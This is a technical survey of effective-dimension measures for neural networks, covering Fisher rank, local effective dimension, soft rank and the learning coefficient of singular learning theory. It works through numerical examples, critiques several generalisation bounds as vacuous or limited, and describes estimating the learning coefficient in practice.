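This rescaling removes the effect of multiplying all parameters by the same number, but not the effect of changing one parameter's units. In a linear regression with 628 samples and two independent inputs of unit variance, q is 100 and the effective dimension is 2.00. Measuring one input in units ten times smaller makes its eigenvalue 100 times larger and lowers the dimension to 1.39.

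The rescaling also lets parameters that have no effect on the predictions raise the dimension. The earlier matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0 has a dimension of 2.75 at M = 10,000. If we add 95 such parameters, the rescaling sets the trace to 100 instead of 5, and the dimension rises to 4.26, although the rank is still 4. MacKay's count at a fixed z would not change.

Berezniuk and colleagues justify their definition with a heuristic argument and do not prove a bound on test error.

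### A bound that requires full rank

Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, prove such a bound for a local version of the dimension. They average only over a ball of radius R around the trained parameters and set q = γM/(2π log M), where γ is an adjustable constant of at most 1. Let d be the resulting local effective dimension. If the loss lies in an interval of length 1, and neither the loss nor the model changes too fast, the proof goes as follows:

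1. Cover the ball with at most c(1 + RS)^D · q^(d/2) boxes, where c depends only on D, and S limits how fast the logarithm of the Fisher matrix changes.
2. Choose the boxes small enough that the generalisation gap changes by at most ξ/2 within each one, where ξ is proportional to R/√q.
3. At the centre of a box, the gap exceeds ξ/2 with probability at most 2exp(−Mξ²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality.
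4. Add these probabilities over all the boxes.

The result limits the probability that the gap exceeds ξ anywhere in the ball:

probability ≤ 2c(1 + RS)^D · q^(d/2) · exp(−Mξ²/2).

The theorem assumes that the Fisher matrix has full rank throughout the parameter space and that its logarithm changes at a bounded rate. The first step uses both assumptions to ensure that a box of the right size at one point is also about the right size at nearby points. A zero eigenvalue has no finite logarithm and would make the box infinitely long.

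In the model f(x) = a·b·x, the box at a = 2, b = 1 extends without limit along the null direction (2, −1). Moving from there to a = 4, b = 0 has zero length under the Fisher matrix at the starting point, but it changes the product a·b from 2 to 0. The box therefore contains very different models, and checking the gap at its centre is not enough.

In 2024, Datres, Leonardi and colleagues objected in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* that the assumption about the logarithm excludes overparameterised models. Two of them, Alessio Figalli and David Sutter, had also worked on the 2021 paper. Abbas and colleagues had written in a footnote that one could relax the full-rank assumption using ideas from an earlier paper, but their theorem keeps the assumption.

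Their numerical example does not give an informative bound either. It uses a network with about 100,000 parameters trained on MNIST, with R = 1/√M and γ = 0.003. For M = 500,000, the paper gives an effective dimension of 23,474, a ξ of 0.0013 and a value of −98,507 for the logarithm of the right-hand side, which would make a larger gap practically impossible. But the formula and constants in the paper give about +34,000 for this logarithm, so the upper limit on the probability is far above 1 and therefore vacuous. Here q is about 18.2, so the number of boxes contributes 11,737 × log 18.2, or about 34,000, while the exponential contributes only −0.44.

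If we leave out c and S, the right-hand side falls below 1 only if ξ exceeds about √(d log q/M). With the same effective dimension, this threshold is 0.37, about 280 times the ξ in the example. The largest possible gap is 1, and MNIST has 60,000 training images, not 500,000.

Abbas and colleagues also prove that the dimension is a continuous function of the Fisher matrix, which matters because in practice people have to approximate the matrix. This continuity holds for any finite q, but their bound on how much the dimension can change contains the reciprocal of the average of √det F, which is infinite if the matrix is singular everywhere. As M grows, the dimension approaches the highest rank of the matrix in the parameter space, and rank is not a continuous function of the matrix.

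### Avoiding the full-rank condition

Datres and colleagues avoid the logarithm of F by using two scales. They divide the parameter space into cubes of side ε^ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and cover each cube with boxes of size ε. Within each cube, they raise every eigenvalue below β = ε^(2−2ζ) to β. Each side of a box is then at most ε/√β = ε^ζ, the side of the cube, so a null direction no longer produces an infinitely long box.

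The raised matrix must also stay roughly constant within each cube. If F changes at a rate of at most L, its relative change across a cube is about Lε^ζ/β = Lε^(3ζ−2), leaving out factors that depend on D. This stays bounded for small ε only if ζ is at least 2/3. Their two-scale effective dimension is

d = ζD + (1 − ζ) log E[det(I + ε^(ζ−1)F^½)]/|log ε^(ζ−1)|,

where the average is over the parameter space and F again has an average trace of D.

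The first term makes this count large even when the rank is small. As ε shrinks, d approaches ζD + (1 − ζ)r, where r is the highest rank. For a network with a million parameters and a highest rank of 10,000, the limit is 670,000 at ζ = 2/3. The theorem therefore covers singular matrices, but null directions do little to reduce d.

The theorem states that for large M, the largest gap in the parameter space is at most Cε, except with probability

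Hε^(−d) · M^(−K/γ), where ε = (log M/γM)^(3/8).

C, H and K are constants that do not depend on M. Apart from ζ ≥ 2/3, the theorem assumes that:

- the model's probabilities are smooth functions of the parameters, which excludes the kinks of ReLU networks
- these probabilities and the true ones lie between two positive constants
- F changes at a bounded rate
- the loss is bounded and does not change too fast.

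The experiments in the paper use ReLU networks and ζ = 0, so the theorem does not cover them.

If C, H and K all equalled 1, the probability would be below 1, and the bound useful, only if Mε^(8/3) exceeded d log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, this would take about 1,070 samples for each unit of d, or more than 700 million for the network with a million parameters. The actual requirement is much larger, because the value of H in the proof contains the factor D^(3D/2). Datres and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee a non-vacuous bound only for models with few parameters relative to the number of samples.

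### Description length and the posterior

Sun and Nielsen return to description length, but without a separate charge for every parameter. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/z, the length of the shortest description is approximately

−log p(data | θ̂) + ½ Σ log(1 + Mλᵢ/z),

where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter vector and the λᵢ are eigenvalues of the sample Fisher matrix. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the prior width divided by the posterior width, so it uses the same two variances as MacKay's derivation. A null direction adds nothing.

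The sum can be far smaller than the usual penalty. Suppose a model has 100,000 parameters and M = 1,000 samples, and its Fisher information matrix has 10 eigenvalues equal to 1, 990 equal to 0.0001, and the rest equal to zero. The Bayesian information criterion adds ½ log M for each parameter, about 345,000 in total. Multiplying ½ log M by the rank instead gives about 3,450. With z = 1, Sun and Nielsen's formula gives about 82.

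One more sample increases this penalty by about N/(2M), where N is the effective dimension of MF at scale z. The description length is also the total loss from predicting each sample using the earlier ones, so N/(2M) is roughly the extra loss on the next sample due to not knowing the parameters. In linear regression this agrees with the earlier bound for all predictors, (σ²/M) · N, because an error of σ² corresponds to a loss of ½.

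This argument applies to a Bayesian predictor that averages over the posterior, and it describes average losses as the data arrive. It does not bound the test error of a single trained network. Sun and Nielsen leave bounds on test error outside the scope of their paper.

Their approximation, which treats the loss as quadratic around θ̂, can also be inaccurate when the matrix is singular. They drop the higher-order terms because these become negligible as M grows, but that happens only in directions along which the posterior narrows. Suppose that every x equals 1, the noise has unit variance, and ab = 2 fits the data exactly in the two-parameter model. The earlier step along the null direction, from a = 2, b = 1 to a = 2 + 2t, b = 1 − t, raises the total loss by 2Mt⁴. For M = 1,000 and t = 1, the increase is 2,000, while the quadratic approximation gives zero. The penalty still grows as half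 the rank times log M where the rank is constant nearby, but the learning coefficient has to replace half the rank where the rank drops, as at a = b = 0.

They also assume that the network predicts every training label with a probability close to 1. For a softmax classifier, this pushes both the sample Fisher matrix and the penalty towards zero, even if the labels are random, so a small penalty would not show that the network had learned anything about new inputs.

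The choice of prior again involves a conflict between invariance and stability. A Gaussian prior depends on the parametrisation and counts equivalent parameter settings several times. Jeffreys' prior, proportional to √det F, is invariant but equals zero wherever F is singular. Sun and Nielsen therefore define it on a smaller set of parameters where F is invertible, but the result depends on which set they choose.

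### The Takeuchi criterion and the soft rank

The Takeuchi information criterion estimates the generalisation gap directly. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss, H the Hessian of that loss and δ = θ̂ − θ*. Moving from θ* to θ̂ raises the expected loss by about ½δᵀHδ and lowers the training loss by about the same amount, so the gap is about δᵀHδ. For large M, the covariance of δ is H⁻¹CH⁻¹/M, where C is the covariance of the loss gradients of single samples. Averaging gives

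expected gap ≈ Tr(CH⁻¹)/M.

If the model is correct, C = H = F. The trace is then D, and the formula becomes Akaike's criterion, D/M. If H is singular, however, it has no inverse and θ* is usually not unique.

With the pseudo-inverse, the estimate for a correct model is rank(F)/M. This is a large-sample result, which works as long as the rank is constant around θ* and M is much larger than the rank. In the earlier linear regression with 100 samples, isotropic inputs and a signal of 5σ², the exact large-size formulas give the following gaps, with the loss defined as the negative log-likelihood:

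| Parameters | Population rank divided by M | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 4.95 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 2.81 |

The estimate is good for 10 parameters, but it is too small by a factor of more than five for 90 and too large by a factor of more than three for 1,000. Using the sample rank instead would give 1.00 in both of the last two rows.

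Shoham and colleagues study networks trained with weight decay, which adds z|θ|²/2 to the average loss. The penalty adds zI to the Hessian and makes it invertible if H has no negative eigenvalues. They prove that for a calibrated network,

limit of M × expected gap ≤ Tr F(F + zI)⁻¹ = N(z),

where F is the Fisher matrix for one sample at θ* and M grows while D stays fixed. They call N(z) the soft rank. As z shrinks, the two sides agree up to an error proportional to z, provided that θ* stays bounded.

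A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the labels are correct, so that a label predicted with 80% probability is correct 80% of the time. The proof also requires the prediction errors and the model's uncertainty to be uncorrelated with the derivatives of the network's outputs. These conditions give C = F = H, so the Takeuchi formula becomes a sum over a single set of eigenvalues.

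The link to weight decay partly answers a well-known objection to measuring the sharpness of the loss, which is that rescaling a network's layers can make the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Rescaling also changes the weight-decay penalty, so training with the penalty constrains the scale. Among all settings with ab = 2, for instance, the penalty is lowest when a and b are both √2 or both −√2. At both points, the nonzero Fisher eigenvalue is 4 and the soft rank at z = 1 is 0.8.

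For a network that is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues propose the estimate αN(z)/M, where α is the trace of C divided by the trace of F. For a classifier, α is approximately the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the average uncertainty in the predictions. An earlier approximation by Thomas and colleagues (2020) used the ratio of traces alone. If the rank is 1,000 and z is close to zero, leaving out the rank makes the estimate 1,000 times too small.

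The ratio α is hard to estimate from training data. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its chosen label a probability of 99%. If it is right on every training input but on only 90% of new inputs, α is about 0.01 on the training data and about 9.9 on the new data. The soft rank is easier to estimate from training data, but it does not reflect this effect of overconfidence. The theorem also requires many more samples than parameters and a unique best θ*, so it does not apply directly to most large networks.

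### Prior probability near the trained network

Null directions are an obstacle when a proof has to invert the Fisher matrix or take its logarithm. They are an advantage in Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, where complexity depends on how much prior probability lies near the trained function. Their pointwise dimension of a function f is

log 1/π(B(f, ε)),

where π is a prior chosen before seeing the data and B(f, ε) is the set of functions within a distance ε of f. The distance compares losses instead of parameters, so different parameter settings with the same predictions all count towards the prior probability of the same ball.

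Suppose a and b have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1. The prior probability that ab lies within 0.1 of 2 is about 0.0073, and within 0.01 it is about 0.00073. Reducing the radius tenfold therefore adds log 10 to the pointwise dimension, as in a model with one parameter. If a and b affected the function separately, it would add 2 log 10. The growth of log 10 matches the Fisher matrix's rank of 1, although the calculation does not use that matrix.

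For losses between 0 and 1, Li and Xu prove that with high probability the following holds for every function at once:

gap ≤ constant × [ε + √(log(1/π(B(f, ε)))/M) + a small term],

with the best choice of ε for each function. For fully connected networks, they turn this into a bound that is roughly proportional to

√((1/M) Σ (n_l + n_{l−1}) d_l),

where n_l is the width of layer l and d_l is the effective dimension of the inputs to that layer. These dimensions come from the eigenvalues of the layers' features, not from the Fisher matrix. The bound does not require full rank or an approximately linear network. According to the paper's experiments, it decreases as networks grow.

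For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of width 1,000 and 10 outputs, trained on 60,000 images, the widths in the formula add up to 4,794. If every d_l is 20, the square root is about 1.26, so the bound is vacuous even before including the constant and the logarithmic factors. If every d_l is 1, the square root is about 0.28. It falls below 1 only if the average d_l, weighted by the widths, is below about 12.5. The bound can therefore be informative at this size only if training compresses the features into very few directions.

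The bound is also difficult to calculate. The version without extra conditions uses a distance that depends partly on the unknown input distribution. Li and Xu prove a second version that uses only the training data, but it assumes that the important directions in the training features match those in the whole population closely enough. Whether this assumption follows from natural conditions on the features is an open problem.

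### What an upper bound establishes

An upper bound on the generalisation gap limits a network's test error without using any test data, provided that the bound's assumptions hold and it is smaller than the largest possible gap. This guarantee can fail with a small stated probability. The bound covers only the difference between training and test error, so guaranteeing a low test error also requires a low training error. For example, a model that always predicts zero has no generalisation gap on average, however bad its predictions are.

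The bound may be far above the true gap between training and test error, because the proofs add up the probabilities of failure over many boxes and allow for the worst parameters in a region, which training may never reach. A high bound is therefore not evidence of a high test error, and a lower bound for one network than for another does not show that the first will predict better.

A bound that depends on a single count must hold for every model with that count. In the isotropic regression with 100 samples, the sample rank is 100 for models with 110, 200 and 1,000 parameters, but their expected gaps are 5.7, 2.3 and 2.8. Any bound on the expected gap that uses only the sample rank and the number of samples must therefore be at least 5.7 for all three.

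## The learning coefficient, a count that includes higher-order directions

The rank does not depend on the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues or on any effect of the parameters beyond first order. At a perfect fit, the expected loss does not change to second order along a null direction, but it may change at fourth or sixth order.

In the earlier model y = θ² + noise, the rank is 0 at θ = 0. But if the true θ is 0, any other θ raises the expected loss by θ⁴/2, so the data still narrow θ down. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* argues from a similar case that the rank is the wrong count here, since an effective dimension of zero would mean that θ had no influence.

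Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2000, replaces half the rank with the learning coefficient, λ, which depends on terms of every order.

### The volume of near-optimal parameters

Let K(θ) be the excess loss, meaning the expected loss at θ minus the lowest expected loss the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(θ) < ε. Watanabe showed that if K is analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) and the parameters lie in a bounded region, then for small ε

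V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the volume to a small ball around one minimum, which gives each minimum its own λ. The global coefficient is the smallest of these local ones over all the best-fitting parameters.

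In a regular model with D parameters, K is approximately quadratic near the best fit. The near-optimal set is an ellipsoid whose D axes are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2) and λ = D/2. For y = θ² + noise, the near-optimal set is an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the predictions adds nothing to λ.

The model f(x) = a·b·x behaves in a more interesting way if the true product is 0. With E[x²] = 1 and unit noise, K = (ab)²/2, and every point on the two axes fits perfectly. At a = 1, b = 0, the excess loss is approximately b²/2, so the rank is 1 and λ = 1/2. At a = b = 0 the rank is 0. To find λ there, let a and b range from −1 to 1 and write s = √(2ε). The condition K < ε becomes |ab| < s, and the fraction of the square that satisfies it is

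s(1 + log 1/s).

Since s is proportional to √ε, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The rank of the Fisher information matrix drops from 1 to 0 at the origin, but λ is 1/2 at every point on the axes.

Because of the logarithm, the fraction approaches a power law slowly as ε shrinks. It is 33% at ε = 0.005, 5.6% at ε = 0.00005 and 0.79% at ε = 0.0000005. The exponents estimated from these two steps are 0.39 and 0.43, so a measurement at a realistic tolerance would underestimate λ.

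Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* that computes λ exactly for two-parameter models whenever K is equivalent to a polynomial. It returns 1/2 for a²b². They also found that λ can fall as a network gets deeper if its layers share weights. For example, the model f(x) = a^L·x has L layers that share the weight a. If the true function is 0, then K = a^(2L)/2 and λ = 1/(2L), so λ is 1/2 for one layer and 1/20 for ten.

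### Test error and model evidence

Watanabe's two main results concern Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over the posterior distribution instead of choosing a single θ. For a large number of samples M:

- the expected test loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/M
- the negative logarithm of the evidence (the probability of the data averaged over the prior) exceeds the loss of the best-fitting parameters by about λ log M − (m − 1) log log M.

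The volume law explains both results. The evidence, divided by the likelihood at the best fit, is roughly the average of exp(−MK) over the prior. Only parameters with K below about 1/M contribute much, and their volume is proportional to M^(−λ), apart from the logarithmic factor. Taking the negative logarithm gives λ log M. One more sample increases this by about λ/M, which is the expected extra loss in predicting that sample, as with the earlier description length.

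In a regular model, these formulas reduce to D/(2M) and the ½D log M term of the Bayesian information criterion. In regression, an excess loss of λ/M corresponds to a squared error of 2σ²λ/M.

The second result also implies that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose one minimum has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but an expected loss lower by 0.01. The posterior favours the first while 0.01M is less than 40 log M, which holds up to about 43,000 samples, and favours the second after that. Watanabe called such switches phase transitions.

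Like the rank, λ does not depend on the size of the nonzero eigenvalues. A quadratic direction adds 1/2 whether its eigenvalue is 100 or 0.000001. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is also invariant under smooth, reversible changes of parameters. This invariance makes λ unstable, as it does any count of this kind. If K = θ⁴ + δθ², then λ is 1/2 for every positive δ and drops to 1/4 at δ = 0.

### How λ relates to the rank

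Let r be the rank of the Fisher matrix at parameters that reproduce the true distribution. There it equals the Hessian of the expected loss. With D parameters in total,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (D − r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give a rigorous proof of the lower inequality, an idea they trace to a sketch in earlier work on attention heads. The upper one comes from a LessWrong post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, last revised in August 2024. Both follow from comparing volumes:

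1. Near a minimum, a result called the splitting lemma provides smooth coordinates u (r of them) and v (D − r of them) in which K = |u|² + g(v). The function g is never negative, and its second derivatives are zero at v = 0. Changing to these coordinates multiplies volumes by a bounded factor, so it does not affect λ.
2. Since K is at least |u|², every near-optimal point has |u| < √ε. The volume is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), which requires λ ≥ r/2.
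3. The function g has no cubic term, because a cubic term changes sign when v does and would make g negative on one side. Near zero, g is therefore at most C|v|⁴ for some constant C.
4. Every point with |u|² < ε/2 and C|v|⁴ < ε/2 is near-optimal. The volume is therefore at least a constant times ε^(r/2) · ε^((D−r)/4), which gives the upper inequality.

The post's first version had a 3 in place of the 4. Dmitry Vaintrob suggested the improvement.

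In the two-parameter model, λ = 1/2 is the lowest possible value for rank 1, which occurs when the true product is 2, and the highest possible value for rank 0, which occurs at the origin when the true product is 0. For y = θ³ + noise at θ = 0, the excess loss is of sixth order in θ, so λ = 1/6, between the limits of 0 and 1/4.

### Three settings that compute the same function

Muta and Imaizumi analyze a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and 26 parameters. The true function is a matrix of rank 1, so the network needs only one of its hidden units. They compare three parameter settings that all produce this function exactly. The Fisher ranks below follow from the earlier formula for linear networks with weight matrices of reduced rank.

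| Rank of W₂ | Rank of W₁ | Fisher rank r | r/2 | λ | r/2 + (26 − r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

In the first two settings, λ is half the rank. In the third, the incoming and outgoing weights of the spare hidden unit are all zero. In suitable coordinates, the excess loss is then equivalent to |s|² + |p|²|q|², where s has 12 coordinates, p has 9 and q has 2. The coordinates in s contribute 6 to λ. The second term is small mostly where q is small, so q's two coordinates contribute another 1. The remaining 3 directions don't appear in the expression and contribute nothing.

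The third setting is simpler than the first by rank but equally complex by λ. This is because λ depends on volume, and settings of the first kind, with rank 14, lie arbitrarily close to the third. The second setting makes the same predictions as the others but has a much higher coefficient, so a local λ is not a property of the function alone.

A second example uses a linear network with three weight matrices. In each setting one of the matrices is zero, so the output is always zero. The paper's formula gives coefficients of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which are half the ranks of 2, 3 and 5. The paper prints the first coefficient as 1/2, which must be a mistake because that value would violate its own theorem.

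### Known coefficients for whole models

The exact value of λ is known for only a few kinds of network. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found it for linear networks with one hidden layer in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the result to linear networks of any depth in 2024. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) treats the case with biases.

For the earlier linear network with 10 inputs, 4 hidden units, 6 outputs and 64 parameters, the global coefficient depends on the rank of the true function:

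| Rank of the true function | Half the lowest Fisher rank at a perfect fit | λ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 15 | 32 |
| 2 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 21 | 32 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 32 |

At typical weights, this network's Fisher information matrix has rank 48. The learning coefficient λ equals half of that, 24, only if the true function uses the network's full width. For simpler functions λ is smaller, but still larger than half the rank at the most degenerate weights.

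The difference can be greater in nonlinear networks. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) bounds λ above by r/2 plus a higher-order term for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function. Suppose a tanh network has one input, one output and 100 hidden units, and the true function is 0. Its output is Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx), and the coefficient of x^k in the power series is proportional to Σ aᵢbᵢ^k for odd k. When the bᵢ are small, higher powers of x have much smaller coefficients, so they matter less. To compute the higher-order term, Kurumadani's rule counts the odd powers in increasing order for as long as the sum of their exponents is at most the number of spare incoming weights, here 100. Since 1 + 3 + 5 + ⋯ + 19 = 100, the rule counts 10 powers. Each adds 1/2 to the bound, so λ ≤ 5.

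For one input, this rule agrees with known exact values. The network has 200 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 100. At the all-zero setting, the Fisher information matrix has rank 0, and the general upper bound on λ is 50. With two or more inputs, the rule can overestimate λ, as Kurumadani shows for some linear networks.

### A covering bound that works equally well with the rank

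Muta and Imaizumi also use λ to bound test error without assuming Bayesian learning. They count how many balls of radius τ it takes to cover all the loss functions that parameters within a distance δ of a global minimum can produce. For τ above a threshold ρ proportional to δ², the number is at most

(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where L limits how fast the loss changes.

The proof first obtains this bound with the rank r as the exponent, by covering the r directions with nonzero eigenvalues and absorbing all movement along null directions into ρ. The last step replaces r with 2λ, which is allowed because r ≤ 2λ. The bound with the rank is therefore at least as good everywhere, and in the third setting above it is better, with an exponent of 12 instead of 14. The theorem shows that a small λ guarantees a small covering number, but it gives no reason to prefer λ to the rank, because the higher-order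 effects that distinguish the two do not enter the exponent.

The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is 96√(2λLB/M) plus a term proportional to δ² and a confidence term, where B is the largest possible loss near the minimum. For a model with 26 parameters and λ = 7, with L = B = 1, the first term drops below 1 only when M exceeds about 129,000 samples. The bound requires training to end within δ of a parameter setting with the lowest possible test error, and the δ² term does not shrink as M grows.

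### Estimating λ in practice

For most networks nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues start from trained parameters θ* and draw parameters θ with probability proportional to

exp(−Mβ L_M(θ) − γ|θ − θ*|²/2),

where L_M is the training loss, β is a constant called the inverse temperature and γ keeps the samples close to θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = Mβ × (average training loss of the samples − training loss at θ*).

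It works because the average excess loss under such a distribution is about λ/(Mβ). Each quadratic direction contributes 1/(2Mβ) and each independent quartic direction contributes 1/(4Mβ), so multiplying by Mβ gives their contributions to λ. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log M. The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step.

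This estimator is closely related to the effective dimension. If the loss is exactly quadratic around θ*, with Hessian eigenvalues h, perfect sampling gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ h/(h + z), where z = γ/(Mβ).

That is half the effective dimension of the Hessian at scale z. The localising term γ therefore makes λ̂ depend on the scale and the choice of parameters, unlike the exact λ. For a quadratic loss, λ̂ is also always below half the rank, although the true λ cannot be.

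Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true value, and the estimates agreed well with it. The agreement held when they evaluated λ̂ at weights found by training instead of at an exact minimum of the expected loss. The estimator can't be checked this way on nonlinear networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares five samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters by how well they reproduce known volume scaling. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter did best, but none of the samplers has a convergence guarantee for such models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports having to tune the sampler's settings to keep its estimates numerically stable.

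Muta and Imaizumi used the estimator to test their rank inequality on networks with the smooth activation function GELU. The networks had 3 inputs and one output, with either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. They set some weights to zero in five ways, each making the output zero, and compared the Hessian's eigenvalues with 2λ̂. The eigenvalues decayed gradually, with no clear gap between zero and nonzero. The number of large eigenvalues was roughly at or below 2λ̂, with some fluctuations.

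They suggest using 2λ to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, since 2λ is guaranteed to be at least the rank. That guarantee applies to the exact λ. With their settings, z is about 0.007, so for a quadratic loss 2λ̂ would roughly count the eigenvalues above 0.007. We would therefore expect 2λ̂ to agree with the number of large eigenvalues, and this agreement is weak evidence about the exact rank.

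The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the inequality. The theorem does not cover these networks, because ReLU is not analytic. In four of the five settings, some units also have incoming weights of zero, so for every input they are exactly at ReLU's kink, where the second derivatives do not exist.

### Language models and compression

Researchers have mainly used λ̂ to follow changes during training. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used it to divide the training of transformers into stages, many of which coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. Wang and colleagues estimated separate coefficients for individual attention heads to study how the heads specialise.

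Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect λ with compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that, for independent samples from a distribution the model can represent, some code describes a model and the data together with a length that exceeds the ideal length by λ log M − (m − 1) log log M, up to a constant. The code is shorter when the volume of near-optimal parameters is larger, because the parameters need less precision.

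They then tested compression on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each training checkpoint, they rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with λ̂, with R² of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave a similar but looser relation, which flattened late in training for the largest model. Adding noise of a fixed size to the weights gave a less clear pattern, and the results for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

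The close linear fit is limited evidence, because both quantities increase during training and anything else that grew steadily over the same checkpoints would also correlate with compressibility. Urdshals and colleagues get similar curves when they plot the number of values against the training step instead of λ̂. Their theoretical formula also gives the wrong order of magnitude. It predicts about (λ/D) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. For ε = 0.5, a λ̂ in the hundreds and 6.9 billion weights, that is less than a millionth of a bit, but storing even two possible values takes one bit.

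Urdshals and colleagues used Mβ = 30 with γ = 300 because the recommended β made sampling unstable. Other choices of β would have given different estimates. With these settings, z is 10 in the quadratic approximation, so most directions with smaller eigenvalues contribute little. This may be one reason the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic and compare λ̂ only between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU.

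### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

Watanabe's results describe an average over the posterior as M grows while the model stays fixed. In practice, a trained network is a single parameter setting found by gradient descent, often with more parameters than samples. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is mature for Bayesian learning, while the corresponding observations for gradient descent remain empirical.

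The difference affects test error even in linear networks. For the network with 64 parameters, a true function of 0 and independent inputs of unit variance, λ = 12, so the Bayesian prediction has an error of about 24σ²/M for large M. Gradient descent that reaches the lowest training error fits the best matrix of rank 4 to the noise. The noise in the least-squares estimate has 60 independent entries of variance σ²/M, and the best fit keeps the 4 largest of its 6 singular values. Their squares make up at least two thirds of the sum of all 6 squares, so the error is at least 40σ²/M. λ is the same for both methods, but λ/M is correct only for the Bayesian one.

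The two methods can also lead to different parameters. In the model a·b·x with a true product of 0, the posterior gradually concentrates near the origin because of the higher multiplicity there. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so it approaches the origin only if a and b start equal in size.

The assumption of large M also matters. For the earlier Fisher matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0, λ is 2 if the null direction is completely free. At z = 1, half the effective dimension is only 1.2 for one sample and 1.7 for 100 samples. The coefficient λ overstates how many directions the data have determined until there are enough data to determine the one with eigenvalue 0.01.

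Defenders of the theory can reply that the volume around a minimum is a property of the loss, regardless of which algorithm found it, and that λ̂ changes sensibly with training. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a small model of how networks store more features than they have units. They found that the loss fell and the coefficient rose both as Bayesian learning received more data and as gradient descent progressed.

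These experiments support using λ̂ to compare runs of the same network. They do not establish that gradient descent tends toward low λ for the same reason the Bayesian posterior does, and the ResNet18 results could arise because the training settings affect both λ̂ and accuracy. Muta and Imaizumi offer their covering bound as a theoretical reply, since it holds for any algorithm that ends close enough to a global minimum of the test error. But that argument supports the rank at least as strongly as λ.

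## Experiments comparing effective dimension with test error

The bounds and large-sample formulas leave open whether any of these counts follows the test error of an actual network. Several groups have measured this, using different matrices and varying the networks in different ways:

| Study | Networks and data | Count | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddox and colleagues | convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 | effective dimension of the Hessian, from about 100 eigenvalues | width and depth |
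| Abbas and colleagues | fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | local effective dimension, divided by the number of parameters | width, share of random labels |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST | rank of the Jacobian | width, noise in inputs and labels |
| Shoham and colleagues | small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | soft rank of the Fisher matrix | architecture, dataset, training settings |
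| Li and Xu | several networks, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10 | effective ranks of the features | network size, training time |

### Width, depth and double descent

Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that double descent also occurs in deep networks as they become wider. Maddox and colleagues reproduced this in 2020 with ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100. They also calculated the effective dimension of the loss Hessian on the training images. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, extra width lowered both the effective dimension and the test loss, even though it added parameters.

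A second experiment varied the width and depth of a convolutional network. The number of parameters predicted test loss poorly. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had higher test loss and effective dimension than deeper networks.

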